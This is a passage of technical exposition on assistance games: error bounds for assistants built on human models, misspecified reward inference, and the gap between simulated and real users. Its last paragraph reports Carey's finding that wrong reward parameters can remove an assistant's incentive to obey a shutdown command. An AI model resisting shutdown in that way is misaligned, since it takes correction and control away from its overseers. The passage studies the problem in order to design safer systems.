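A proof about a team-optimal pair applies only when the two rules are played together. For example, the theorem for action-separable games guarantees the full reward only when R3 is paired with H2. In the block task, the average reward falls from 2 to 1.2 when R3 is paired with a literal human. The learning guarantees of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also require the human to follow the planning algorithm.

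If a designer knows a human model's error, they can bound how much worse the best response to the model does with a real person than the best response to that person. Suppose total scores run from 0 to 1 and that, in any situation, the model's and the person's choices can be paired so that they differ with probability at most δ. Under this pairing, the two behave identically over T steps with probability at least 1 − Tδ. Any assistant's average score with the person is therefore within Tδ of its average score with the model, so the assistant that is best for the model scores within 2Tδ of the best response to the person.

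For one exchange and δ = 0.01, the assistant loses at most 0.02. For the 1,500 steps of a Minecraft episode, the bound guarantees nothing unless δ is below 1 in 3,000. The bound also covers only the assistant's half of the joint policy, and the best response to a person with poor habits may still be far below the team optimum.

An assistant can also achieve a small average loss without having understood the person. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Under further assumptions, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error, and in the paper's experiments, better human models consistently gave better inferences.

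When no bound applies, the designer has to measure how well the assistant and real people perform together. The Minecraft study supports a claim about 16 people building houses, and the comparison of simulated users supports a claim about 283 people doing writing tasks. The gap between 88.5 in simulation and 51 percent with people shows that a score with a simulated user supports neither kind of claim.

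In the original off-switch game, there is always a team-optimal pair of policies in which the assistant waits for the human's approval. But Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes cases in which a mistake in the reward function's parameters removes the assistant's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The assistant obeys only as long as it treats the command as evidence about what is valuable, and the wrong parameters can stop it from doing so. Carey argues for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly, so that safety does not depend on the entire prior and reward function being right.
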